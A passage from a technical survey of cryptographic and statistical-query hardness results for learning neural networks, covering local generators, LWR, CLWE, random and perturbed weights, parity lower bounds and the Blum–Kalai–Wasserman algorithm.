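We fix the learner first and then choose the problem. The learner uses some polynomial number of examples, so we choose s large enough to supply them. The assumption then provides a rule P with some constant k. Since 2^k is also constant, q(n) eventually exceeds it. Daniely and colleagues had pointed out that choosing the problem after the learner is fixed is an advantage over cryptography, which needs a single problem that defeats every algorithm.

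So if local generators exist, no efficient learner exists for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks whose number of hidden neurons grows with n, even if the output has no activation. This proof uses a rather special input distribution, since every input is an encoded list. With n^ε hidden neurons, for any constant ε > 0, and a ReLU on the output, Daniely and Vardi prove hardness for inputs made of independent random bits, each 0 with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 1/n, a block is valid, meaning it contains exactly one 0, about 1/e of the time, so about 5% of random inputs have three valid blocks. We replace these inputs with encoded lists from the challenge and give all other inputs the same label. The extra neurons recognise the invalid inputs.

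With a second hidden layer, networks are hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly random bits, because the input can give each position in binary and the extra layer can decode it. Proving hardness for Gaussian inputs takes more work.

### A constant number of neurons

None of this covers networks whose number of neurons stays fixed as *n* grows. For those, the proof has to relate the number of neurons to the number of output bits, so knowing that some rule *P* works isn't enough. Daniely and Vardi therefore make a stronger assumption about a particular rule, XOR-MAJ, which Applebaum and Lovett proposed. It XORs *a* seed bits together with the majority value of *b* other seed bits. Applebaum and Lovett conjecture that *n^s* output bits look random if *a* is at least 5*s* and *b* is more than 36*s*.

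For this rule there is a more economical network. Let u be the number of 1s among the a bits, and let v be the number of 1s among the b bits minus b/2, rounded down. The majority is 1 exactly when v > 0. For each possible value i of u, consider the inequality

b(u − i)² + v > 0 if i is even, or b(u − i)² + 1 − v > 0 if i is odd

When u differs from i, the squared term is so large that the inequality always holds. When u equals i, the inequality holds exactly when the output bit is 1. So all the inequalities hold if the output bit is 1, and exactly one fails if it is 0.

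For a given seed, u and v are linear functions of an input that marks the positions on the list. Adding pairwise products to the input, as Klivans and Sherstov do, therefore makes these inequalities linear too. Two ReLU neurons can check each inequality, so about 2a neurons compute the generator's output, regardless of n.

If the network has h neurons, then a is about h/2, and by the conjecture the generator is secure with n^(h/10) output bits. A learner that needed fewer examples than this would break the generator. The pairwise products raise the number of inputs N to about 2n², so the learner needs about N^(h/20) examples. With some slack, Daniely and Vardi get a minimum running time of order N^(h/21). For 210 neurons this is N^10, but for 21 or fewer it is no more than the time needed to read one input. The bound is polynomial for any fixed number of neurons, so efficient learners may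 still exist for each size, but the exponent in their running time would have to grow in proportion to the number of neurons.

### How safe is the generator?

The rule in the toy example belongs to the XOR-AND family, which is insecure once the output has n^2.01 bits, according to *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025). XOR-MAJ was suggested as a replacement for this family, which researchers once thought might be secure. The paper also notes that subexponential-time algorithms can distinguish the output of any local generator from random bits if the output is more than a constant factor longer than the seed. The assumption can therefore hold only against algorithms much faster than these, whereas the lattice problems behind LWE may well take exponential time.

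The choice of lists matters too. Applebaum and Raykov conjectured that XOR-MAJ is secure for any lists that spread out well enough, meaning that every small group of lists covers many different positions. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which the lists spread out well but an efficient algorithm can still recognise the generator's output. The counterexample does not affect Daniely and Vardi's theorems, because their lists are random. The results for a growing number of neurons are also less exposed to such attacks, because they only need some rule to be secure. Applebaum showed in 2013 that such a rule exists if recovering a seed from the output is hard for a suitable type of rule.

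### Are the hard weights unusual?

The weights in these networks encode a secret seed, which real weights presumably don't. If hard weights are rare, some property of typical weights might make learning easy. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, tested this idea on networks with random weights.

The networks have n inputs and one hidden layer of about log² n ReLU neurons without biases. The neurons' outputs are summed, and the sum is clipped to between 0 and 1. A second hidden layer of two ReLU neurons could do the clipping. The hidden weights are drawn from a standard distribution, such as independent normal or uniform numbers, or a random point on a sphere for each neuron. An adversary who knows the weights then chooses the distribution of the inputs. Under the K-SAT assumption, no efficient learner can reach an average squared error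 of 1/10 with probability 3/4 over the weights and its own random choices.

Therefore, no property shared by at least 90% of such networks can make them efficiently learnable for every input distribution. The theorem also covers simple convolutional networks, which apply one set of random weights to successive patches of the input. It holds even if the weights follow Xavier initialization, a common way to set weights before training, and the input vectors have length at most √n.

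The proof moves the difficulty from the weights to the inputs. It starts from a hard network whose nonzero weights are all +1 or −1. Suppose one weight is −1 and its input is 3. We draw a random number, say 0.5, multiply the weight by it and divide the input by it. The weight is now −0.5 and the input is 6, but their product is still −3, so the label does not change. If the random number comes from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, the new weight has that same distribution, whichever sign the old weight had. We don't need to know the old weight, because we only change the inputs. For a fully connected layer with weight matrix W, we use a random invertible matrix M instead of the random number. The new weights are MW, and each input x becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹x.

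A learner for random weights could therefore learn the original hard network. But the new inputs depend on M, so they are not independent of the new weights. The theorem does not rule out an efficient learner for random weights and independent inputs, and real data are not chosen by an adversary who knows the target network.

Smoothed analysis is another way to rule out highly unusual weights. An adversary picks the weights, random noise changes each of them slightly, and the learner only has to succeed for most outcomes of the noise. If hard weights were isolated points surrounded by easy ones, the noise would make learning easy. Noise does make learning easy for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. In 2021 Awasthi and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for all such networks with a non-degenerate weight matrix, meaning that its smallest singular value is not too close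 to zero. A little noise almost always makes a matrix non-degenerate.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, show that noise does not help in the same way when the network has a second hidden layer. They add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to every weight and bias of a network with two hidden layers, a ReLU on the output and Gaussian inputs. If local generators exist, no learner succeeds in time polynomial in 1/τ and the other parameters. Under the same assumption, these networks are also hard to learn when every weight matrix is non-degenerate. With three hidden layers, the result holds without a ReLU on the output.

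The proof by Daniely and colleagues hides a seed in the weights as before, but now the labels have to match a perturbed network, some of whose weights depend on the unknown seed. They solve this by leaving a margin for the noise. The output neuron has a bias of 1 and subtracts the outputs of the second hidden layer. Every neuron in that layer receives an input of at most −1 when the output should be 1, and at least one receives 2 or more when the output should be 0. The noise is small enough to change each neuron's input by at most ½ and each weight or bias by at most 0.1. Neurons that should be off therefore stay off, and a neuron that should be on subtracts at least 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is more than the perturbed bias of at most 1.1. The output is then either 0 or exactly the perturbed bias, which we know because we drew the noise ourselves. Gaussian inputs that fall close to the threshold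 between a 0 and a 1 require some extra neurons.

The noise in this proof shrinks polynomially as the dimension grows, so the theorem leaves open whether constant-size noise would make these networks easy to learn.

Daniely and colleagues also prove that networks with a single hidden layer and a ReLU on the output are hard to learn when noise perturbs both the weights and the inputs. Before the noise is added, each of the d input coordinates is independently 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise. This result is consistent with the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, because their networks have no ReLU on the output and their inputs are Gaussian from the start. Here, a little noise leaves the coordinates clustered around 0 and 1, so they can still encode the generator's lists.

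## Does it help if the inputs are Gaussian?

In most of the proofs so far, the inputs are ciphertexts, encoded lists or slabs, so much of the difficulty comes from the input distribution. Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent draws from the standard bell curve, have the same distribution in every direction, whatever the target is. Theorists hoped that such simple inputs would make shallow networks easy to learn.

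One reason for this hope is that averages can reveal the weights. For a single ReLU neuron σ(w·x) and Gaussian x, the average of the label times the input is w/2. With several neurons, this average gives only a combination of their weight vectors. But if the vectors are linearly independent, a learner can separate them by also averaging the label times products of several input coordinates. Chen and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers with algorithms for Gaussian inputs, but the ones that run in polynomial time all need a single hidden layer and some condition on the weights.

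Gaussian inputs help when the network is small. In 2020 Chen, Klivans and Meka gave an algorithm for ReLU networks of any depth without biases. Its running time is a fixed polynomial in the input dimension d, times a factor that depends only on the network's size and the desired accuracy. On arbitrary inputs, the exponent of d has to grow with the number of neurons if the XOR-MAJ generator is secure.

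Gaussian inputs mostly don't help when the network grows with d. Theorists proved that learning is still hard, first for networks with three hidden layers, then for two, and finally for one with slightly noisy labels.

### Signs as bits

Daniely and Vardi, in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, extended hardness from bits to Gaussian inputs. They turn each coordinate of a Gaussian vector into a bit, which is 1 if the coordinate is positive and 0 if it is negative. Applying a hard function f to these bits gives a natural target, but its value can jump when a coordinate crosses zero. A ReLU network with enormous weights could approximate these jumps as closely as we like, and hardness would carry over trivially, so the interesting theorems limit the weights to polynomial size.

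The solution is the network that Chen and colleagues later reused for queries:

ReLU(f(N₁(z)) − N₂(z))

As before, N₁ turns signs into bits, and N₂ blanks out the output when any coordinate lies in a narrow band around zero.

To prove hardness for random examples, we have to turn examples of f into Gaussian examples of this network without knowing f. Suppose we have random bits x = 101 with label y. We draw a random size for each coordinate, say 0.8, 1.3 and 0.4, and use the bits as signs to get z = (0.8, −1.3, 0.4). This is a standard Gaussian vector because the bits were uniformly random. Its label is ReLU(y − N₂(z)), which we can compute from y and z. Here no coordinate is near zero, so the label is y. If the third size had been inside the band around zero, the label would have been 0 regardless of y. After training, we can predict f on new bits by giving the learner's predictor a vector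 with the matching signs, because the band is narrow enough for most vectors to avoid it.

In Daniely and Vardi's own proof, the bits encode a local generator's lists and are 0 with probability 1/n, so the threshold is the value that a Gaussian number falls below with probability 1/n. The method does not require the inputs to be exactly Gaussian. Chen and colleagues note that their version works for any independent coordinates that do not concentrate too heavily around single values.

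Papers disagree about how many layers this theorem's networks have. As Daniely and Vardi define them, the networks have two hidden layers, one that turns the numbers into bits and one that computes the generator's rule, followed by an output neuron that does the subtraction and applies the last ReLU. Daniely and Vardi call the networks depth-3 because they count the output neuron as a layer. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, describe the same networks as having two hidden layers. Chen and colleagues count every nonlinear layer and get three, which is also reasonable because a ReLU on the output does the same as a third hidden layer with a single neuron.

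### Rounding instead of errors

Chen and colleagues removed the ReLU on the output, which leaves two hidden layers. Their method requires a hard function that depends only on one whole number with polynomially many possible values. Daniely and Vardi's function does not have this form, but parity does, since it depends only on the number of ones in the hidden subset. However, a learner could recover parity's input bits from the signs of the Gaussian inputs and then find the subset by Gaussian elimination. The random errors of LWE would prevent this, but noise-free labels cannot include them.

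Learning with rounding (LWR), which Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen introduced in 2012, replaces the errors with rounding. Its label is

y = (1/p) · round((p/q) · (w·x mod q))

where w is a secret vector of whole numbers mod q, x is a random vector of the same kind, and p is smaller than q. With q = 16 and p = 4, for example, the values 3, 4 and 5 of w·x mod 16 all give the label ¼. The learner loses the low-order part of w·x, as it would with random errors, but equal inputs always get equal labels.

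Before it is reduced mod q, w·x is a whole number of polynomial size, so one hidden layer can compute the label from it, with a few neurons for each possible value. If the input gives the entries of x in binary, w·x is still a linear function of the bits. So if LWR is hard, networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even on uniformly random bits. Daniely and Vardi needed a second hidden layer for such inputs.

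For Gaussian inputs, the network also needs a way to blank out bad inputs without the final ReLU. Take two coordinates with warning signals s₁ and s₂, which equal 1 inside the band. For any function ψ, the combination

ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1)

is zero whenever s₁ or s₂ equals 1, because the terms cancel in pairs. For d coordinates, the same pattern has 2^d terms. Chen and colleagues therefore make the bands so narrow that more than a few coordinates almost never fall inside them at once, and they construct a shorter combination that handles only the likely cases. It is still slightly larger than any polynomial in the dimension of the LWR problem. They add irrelevant inputs until the network's size is polynomial in the total number of inputs, which means they must assume that LWR is hard even for slightly more than polynomial time.

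Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns ReLU networks with two hidden layers from noise-free Gaussian examples. However, the theorem rules out only learners that reach a smaller error than a predictor that always answers 0. That predictor's error is already tiny because the network outputs zero unless some coordinate lies in a band or at its edge, which is rare. The error the theorem requires is still at least one over a polynomial.

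### A wave along a hidden direction

To reach a single hidden layer, theorists used a problem that has Gaussian inputs from the start. In continuous LWE (CLWE), each example consists of a Gaussian vector x and the number

z = γ w·x + noise, modulo 1

where w is a secret vector of length 1, γ is called the frequency, and the noise is a small Gaussian number. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random. Examples with nearly equal z lie in thin parallel slabs, 1/γ apart, much like the slabs in Tiegel's proof. In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that the task is hard if γ is at least 2√d and the noise is no smaller than one over a polynomial. An efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates the length of the shortest vector in every lattice to within a polynomial factor.

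Song and colleagues turned CLWE into a learning problem for a periodic neuron, which computes φ(γ w·x), where φ has period 1. Their main example is the cosine neuron, cos(2πγ w·x). With d = 100 and γ = 20, w·x mostly lies between −2 and 2, so the cosine goes through about 80 periods. A guess at w has to be very accurate to be useful, because a small error in the direction shifts the outer waves by more than half a period. They show that a guess within 1/(4πγ) of w, about 0.004 here, is good enough for weak learning.

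A learner with unlimited time could test a fine grid of directions and keep the one that fits the most examples. Song and colleagues prove that this works with only about d log γ examples, even if the noise is a small constant. But the number of directions grows exponentially with d, so here too the obstacle is the time the search takes.

The proof that no efficient algorithm does better is short. Given a CLWE example (x, z), we compute φ(z). Because φ has period 1, the reduction modulo 1 doesn't affect φ(z), which equals the periodic neuron's output plus a small error from the noise. A learner that tolerates such errors will predict φ(z) better than any constant does, which is impossible if z is uniformly random. As in the earlier proofs, we can therefore tell the two cases apart by the learner's error on fresh examples.

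This proof has two weaknesses. First, the errors in the labels are small but depend on where the example lies on the wave, so the theorem covers only learners that can withstand adversarial noise, meaning any errors up to a given size. Second, the proof uses a cosine, which a ReLU network with one hidden layer can only approximate. The approximation can be close, but it adds more errors of the same kind.

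### From the wave to a ReLU network

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, remove both weaknesses. They deal with the awkward errors by adding more noise. Suppose the learner uses m examples and expects Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in the labels. We take CLWE examples whose noise has standard deviation σ/(100m), compute φ(z), and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each label. The added noise is much larger than the original error. For φ with slope at most 1, Li and colleagues' bound implies that no test on all m examples together can distinguish the result from Gaussian noise with an advantage of more than 0.4%. The learner therefore succeeds almost as often as it would with Gaussian noise. We can make the CLWE noise this small because CLWE is hard for every inverse-polynomial amount of noise.

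Instead of approximating a cosine, they choose a φ that ReLU neurons can reproduce exactly. It is a triangle wave, which rises and falls between −¼ and ¼ with slopes of 1 and −1. Six neurons produce two periods of it:

σ(t + 1) − 2σ(t + ¾) + 2σ(t + ¼) − 2σ(t − ¼) + 2σ(t − ¾) − σ(t − 1)

```
    /\      /\
___/  \    /  \    ___
       \  /    \  /
        \/      \/
  -1       0       1
```

Each neuron changes the slope at the point where it switches on:

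| t | −1 | −¾ | −¼ | ¼ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| Slope to the right of t | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In general, 4R + 2 neurons reproduce the wave exactly for t between −R and R, and output 0 elsewhere. Setting t = γ w·x gives a one-hidden-layer network with d inputs. With d = 100 and γ = 20, R = 100 covers five standard deviations of γ w·x on either side. The network then has 402 neurons and differs from the infinite wave on fewer than one input in a million.

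The theorem uses a frequency of 2√d. R has to grow a little faster than the frequency to cover nearly all Gaussian inputs, so the theorem applies to networks whose width (the number of hidden neurons) grows faster than √(d log d). The labels carry Gaussian noise, which may be as small as any inverse polynomial in d. Li and colleagues prove that even weak learning is then hard, unless an efficient quantum algorithm can approximate the shortest vector in every lattice to within a polynomial factor. Hard here means that no efficient learner can get its average squared error noticeably below that of the best constant guess. This result is much stronger than the one for two hidden layers, where the constant guess was already nearly right.

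The theorem also explains why the successful algorithms for Gaussian inputs need conditions on the weights. All the neurons in the triangle wave have the same weight vector, γw, and differ only in their biases, so their weight matrix has rank one. The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues requires a non-degenerate weight matrix, so it does not apply.

### When the labels are almost perfect

The noise in these theorems is small, but it is necessary, at least for the cosine neuron. Song and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns the cosine neuron from d + 1 examples if the noise is exponentially small. It uses LLL, a method for finding short vectors in lattices that Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982.

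Take the simplest case, with a single input and the label cos(2πux), where the unknown number u stands for γw. Let u = 2.3, and let the two inputs be 1 and −0.61. The learner sees the two cosines. By applying the inverse cosine, it finds that u lies 0.3 from a whole number and −0.61u lies 0.403 from a whole number. It does not know which whole numbers these are, or on which side of them the values lie, so it writes

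u = 0.3ε₁ + K₁ and −0.61u = 0.403ε₂ + K₂

with unknown signs ε₁ and ε₂ and unknown whole numbers K₁ and K₂. Adding 0.61 times the first equation to the second eliminates u:

0.183ε₁ + 0.61K₁ + 0.403ε₂ + K₂ = 0

The solution is ε₁ = 1, K₁ = 2, ε₂ = −1 and K₂ = −1, which gives u = 2.3. Reversing all four signs gives u = −2.3, which has the same cosine. No other solution has whole numbers below 50.

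With d inputs, the learner needs d + 1 examples, because d + 1 vectors in d dimensions always satisfy some linear relation. The same elimination leaves one equation in 2d + 2 unknown whole numbers. Trying all the combinations would take exponential time, but the whole-number solutions form a lattice, and the true solution is an unusually short vector in it. LLL finds a short lattice vector in polynomial time, though it may be exponentially longer than the shortest one. If the coefficients are accurate to enough digits, every false solution is so much longer than the true one that LLL still finds the true one or a multiple of it. Once the signs and whole numbers are known, the learner can find w by solving linear equations.

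Song and colleagues prove that the algorithm works when the noise is at most exp(−(d log d)³), where d is the number of inputs. For ten inputs, this guarantee requires labels correct to about 5,300 decimal places, whereas standard computer arithmetic carries about 16. With inverse-polynomial noise, the number of correct digits is only proportional to log d, and far too many false solutions fit.

Li and colleagues extend their hardness theorem to noise as small as 2^(−d^η), for any constant η below ½. This requires the stronger assumption that no efficient quantum algorithm can approximate shortest lattice vectors to within certain subexponential factors. Such an algorithm would greatly improve on LLL. They leave open whether some algorithm can learn all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks from Gaussian inputs when the noise is exponentially small. They doubt such an algorithm would be very useful,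 since real data always contain more noise than that.

Even a single neuron becomes hard to learn when the labels are much noisier. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) considers data in which positive labels are slightly more common than negative ones on one side of some plane through the origin. Under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect this excess, even if it shrinks as slowly as one over a power of log d.

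### Which theorem needs which assumption

The table lists the main cryptographic hardness results, all of which apply to improper learners. "Small noise" means noise that shrinks like one over a polynomial.

| Assumption | Hard to learn | Inputs | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA is secure | Threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, Boolean formulas, finite automata | Ciphertexts | Noise-free | Kearns and Valiant |
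| Decisional Diffie–Hellman | ReLU networks with six hidden layers, even with queries | Gaussian | Noise-free | Chen and colleagues |
| Lattice problems have no polynomial-time quantum algorithm (via LWE) | Intersections of n^ε halfspaces | Ciphertexts | Noise-free | Klivans and Sherstov |
| Lattice problems take exponential time, even for quantum algorithms (via CLWE) | Intersections of slightly more than log log N halfspaces | Products of slab coordinates | Noise-free | Tiegel |
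| Random K-SAT is hard to refute | One hidden layer with more than log n neurons and an activation on the output | Bundles of clauses | Noise-free | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz |
| Random K-SAT is hard to refute | One hidden layer with random weights and a clipped output | Chosen to suit the weights | Noise-free | Daniely and Vardi (2020) |
| Local generators exist | One hidden layer with any growing number of neurons | Encoded lists | Noise-free | Daniely and Vardi (2021) |
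| Local generators exist | Two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output | Gaussian | Noise-free | Daniely and Vardi (2021) |
| LWR is hard | One hidden layer | Uniform bits | Noise-free | Chen and colleagues |
| LWR is hard for slightly more than polynomial time | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | Noise-free | Chen and colleagues |
| Lattice problems have no polynomial-time quantum algorithm (via CLWE) | A cosine neuron | Gaussian | Small adversarial noise | Song and colleagues |
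| Lattice problems have no polynomial-time quantum algorithm (via CLWE) | One hidden layer wider than √(d log d) | Gaussian | Small Gaussian noise | Li and colleagues |
| A cryptographic assumption against subexponential-time algorithms | One halfspace through the origin | Gaussian | Very noisy | *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* |

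The lattice assumptions have the best support, because they only require lattice problems to be hard in the worst case. The assumptions about K-SAT and local generators require random instances to be hard, and cryptanalysts have broken some local generators, though not the ones these proofs need. The support for LWR is in between. LWR is provably as hard as LWE if the number of examples is small compared with the modulus q, but the learning theorems need it to stay hard for any polynomial number of examples. That is a conjecture, although several proposed encryption schemes rely on LWR or its variants.

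### The assumptions in late 2026

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal research version of its Claude model had found. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The attack solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. Such running times, for example n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

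The attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes encryption with module lattices more efficient. The learning theorems rely on general lattices and plain LWE, which lack this structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. The group considers this meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure.

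If someone extended the attack to general lattices and it ran in quasi-polynomial time, it would refute Tiegel's assumption that lattice problems take exponential time. It would not refute the assumptions of Klivans and Sherstov or of Li and colleagues, which only rule out polynomial-time algorithms, but their networks might then be learnable in quasi-polynomial time.

Martin reports that social media claims that AI had broken RSA were false. But a large quantum computer could break both RSA and Diffie–Hellman by a method known since the 1990s, and CIRG notes that this would take far fewer quantum resources than the new lattice attack. Theorems that depend on their security therefore apply only to learners that run on ordinary computers.

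## What can a learner not find if it sees only averages?

Hardness results for learners that see only averages over the data need no unproved assumptions, unlike the cryptographic theorems. The main example of a hard function is parity, which is 1 if a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. These results matter for neural networks because gradient descent also uses averages.

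### Queries and tolerances

Kearns wanted a general way to make learning algorithms withstand wrong labels. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (1998), he replaced the learner's examples with an oracle, an imagined source that gives out only averages. A statistical query consists of a function q(x, y), which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every labelled example, and a tolerance τ. The oracle may return any number within τ of the true average of q(x, f(x)) over the input distribution, where f(x) is the correct label for x. If the true average is 0.5 and τ is 0.001, the oracle may return any number from 0.499 to 0.501.

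A statistical query (SQ) algorithm is efficient if the number of queries, the time to evaluate q, and 1/τ are all at most polynomial. The limit on 1/τ is essential because a learner with exact averages could ask how often a random example consists of one particular n-bit input x₀ with the label 1. For uniformly random inputs, the answer is 2⁻ⁿ if f(x₀) = 1 and 0 otherwise. So exact averages would be as good as membership queries, as Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994) point out in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*.

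Anyone with enough random examples can simulate the oracle by averaging q over them. The number of examples needed grows as 1/τ², so a tolerance of 0.001 requires several million. The learner can also correct for random errors in the labels. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, and noise flips each label with probability η. The average of the label times any function of the input is then multiplied by 1 − 2η. With 10% noise, a true average of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and dividing by 0.8 restores it. Every efficient SQ learner therefore also works with noisy labels. Kearns found that practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable was learnable from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parities.

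### Gradients are averages

With labels of 1 and −1, we can split any query into two parts:

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + y · ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]

The first part does not depend on the label, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute its average without the oracle. The second part is the label times a function h(x) that lies between −1 and 1. A correlational SQ (CSQ) algorithm can query only averages of this second kind. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) credits the split to Bshouty and Feldman. Because of the split, CSQ algorithms are as powerful as general SQ algorithms when the input distribution is known. When the distribution is unknown, CSQ algorithms are weaker and cannot, for example, learn halfspaces.

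Now take a network N with squared loss, where L is the average of ½(N(x) − y)². The gradient has one coordinate for each weight wⱼ:

∂L/∂wⱼ = average of N(x) · ∂N/∂wⱼ − average of y · ∂N/∂wⱼ

Only the second average involves the target, and Zhao notes that it is a correlational query. If the derivative ∂N/∂wⱼ can be as large as 50, the learner divides it by 50 to get an allowed query and asks for a tolerance 50 times smaller. When there are only two labels, the same holds for other losses, because the split above applies to them too.

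Full-batch gradient descent computes these averages over the whole training set at every step, which amounts to one query per weight. *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala) shows that other popular gradient-based methods also need only statistical queries. The statistical query model applies as long as training does not depend on differences in the gradient smaller than the tolerance. Small batches or very precise arithmetic can violate this condition.

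### Why the parities stay hidden

Let each input x be a string of n uniformly random bits. For each subset S of the positions, let χ_S(x) be 1 if x has an even number of ones in S and −1 if it has an odd number. There are 2ⁿ of these functions, called parities, counting the one for the empty subset, and the target is one of them.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. If we multiply χ_S by χ_T, the positions in both subsets count twice and cancel, which leaves the parity of the positions in exactly one subset. Because S and T differ, there is at least one such position, and flipping its bit changes the sign of the product. The product is therefore 1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so its average is 0.

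A function on n bits is a list of 2ⁿ values, so the 2ⁿ parities work like a set of perpendicular axes for all such functions. Any function h is a sum of parities, each multiplied by its correlation with h, meaning the average of h · χ_S. By Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem for these axes, the squares of all the correlations add up to the average of h². Here is an example with two bits, where h is −1 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise:

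| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Correlation with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Parity of no bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Parity of the first bit | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ½ |
| Parity of the second bit | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Parity of both bits | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −½ |

The four squares are ¼ each and add up to 1, the average of h².

If h stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with the parities add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with h larger than τ in size, and for all the others, the oracle may answer 0. If the oracle answers 0 to every correlational query, each answer rules out at most 1/τ² targets, so Q queries rule out at most Q/τ².

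The learner must eventually output a predictor. If the predictor is right with probability ½ + γ, its correlation with the target is 2γ, and by the same argument this can hold for at most 1/(4γ²) parities. A learner that always succeeds therefore needs

Q ≥ τ²(2ⁿ − 1/(4γ²))

queries. Otherwise there is some parity that fits all the answers but that the predictor gets right with probability less than ½ + γ. The proof covers all statistical queries, not only correlational ones, because of the split into two parts. It also covers weak learners, for which γ may be as small as one over a polynomial.

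For 60 bits there are about 10^18 parities. With τ = 0.001, one query can test at most a million of them, so the learner needs about 10^12 queries. Gradient descent on a network with a million weights makes a million queries per step, so it would need about a million steps, which is feasible. But the bound doubles with every extra bit, so for 100 bits the same network would need about 10^18 steps.

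An oracle that always answers 0 is almost exactly right for most parities. A random 60-bit parity typically has a correlation of about one in a billion with any given h. If a learner makes a billion queries with tolerance 0.001, the chance that 0 is outside the tolerance for even one of them is less than one in a thousand. Kearns's own proof is similar. He showed that the true answer to a query with values 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2) across n-bit parities.

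*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) applies the same argument to the whole gradient at once, which gives a bound that does not depend separately on the number of weights. Let G² be the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For a random parity on n bits, the average squared distance between the gradient of the loss and a fixed vector, the same for all targets, is at most G²/2ⁿ. If G = 1,000, the typical difference is at most about one millionth with 60 bits and about 10^(−12) with 100 bits. The result holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help unless it also increases G enormously.

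The bound depends on the number of parities that could be the target. If the subset is known to contain only three of the 60 positions, there are 34,220 candidates, and the learner can query the target's correlation with each in turn. A single parity fixed in advance is not hard in this sense, because it could be built into the learner.

### Eighty examples are enough

A learner that sees individual examples can find a parity easily. Write the hidden subset as a string c of n bits, with a 1 at each position in the subset. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2, in which c·x equals 1 if the number of ones in the subset is odd, and 0 if it is even. For n = 3, suppose the examples are

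c₁ + c₂ = 1
c₂ + c₃ = 1
c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

Adding the first and third equations modulo 2 gives c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the subset consists of the first and third positions.

Gaussian elimination does this for any n. It needs enough examples to determine all the unknowns, but random equations are rarely redundant. With 60 bits, 80 random examples fail to determine c less than one time in a million, and solving the equations takes a few hundred thousand bit operations. A learner restricted to statistical queries would need about 10^12 averages, each over millions of examples.

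Elimination works by adding particular equations together so that unknowns cancel. A learner that sees only averages can't do this, because averaging over all the equations loses the individual ones. The lattice method that learns a cosine neuron from almost perfect labels also uses individual equations.

SQ lower bounds are therefore unconditional, but they apply only to SQ algorithms. They hold no matter how much the learner computes between queries, so they would remain true even if P equaled NP, which would make the cryptographic assumptions false. But an SQ lower bound alone gives no reason to think that other algorithms must fail, and some other algorithms do learn noise-free parity efficiently.

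### Parity with wrong labels

Elimination stops working when some of the labels are wrong. If noise flips each label with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s

For 60 bits, elimination typically adds up about 30 equations to find each bit of c. With 25% noise, each resulting bit is correct with probability 50.00000005%, which is almost no better than guessing. Noisy parity is like learning with errors with a modulus of 2, and elimination fails on learning with errors for the same reason.

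Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, reduced the damage by adding up far fewer equations. To find the first of 60 bits, their method works as follows:

1. Draw about three million examples and divide each input into three blocks of 20 bits.
2. Group the examples by their last block, which has about a million possible values. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others modulo 2, and discard it. The last block of every remaining input is now zero.
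3. Do the same with the middle block. About a million inputs remain, each the sum of four original ones, and only their first block can contain ones.
4. Look for the input 100…0, whose label is the first bit of c. It appears with a probability of about 63%. If it does not, start again.

With 25% noise, a sum of four labels is correct with probability 53%. Repeating this several thousand times with new examples and taking a majority vote almost certainly gives the right bit. To find the other bits, the learner shifts the positions and repeats the process. This takes an enormous number of examples, but far fewer steps than trying all 10^18 parities.

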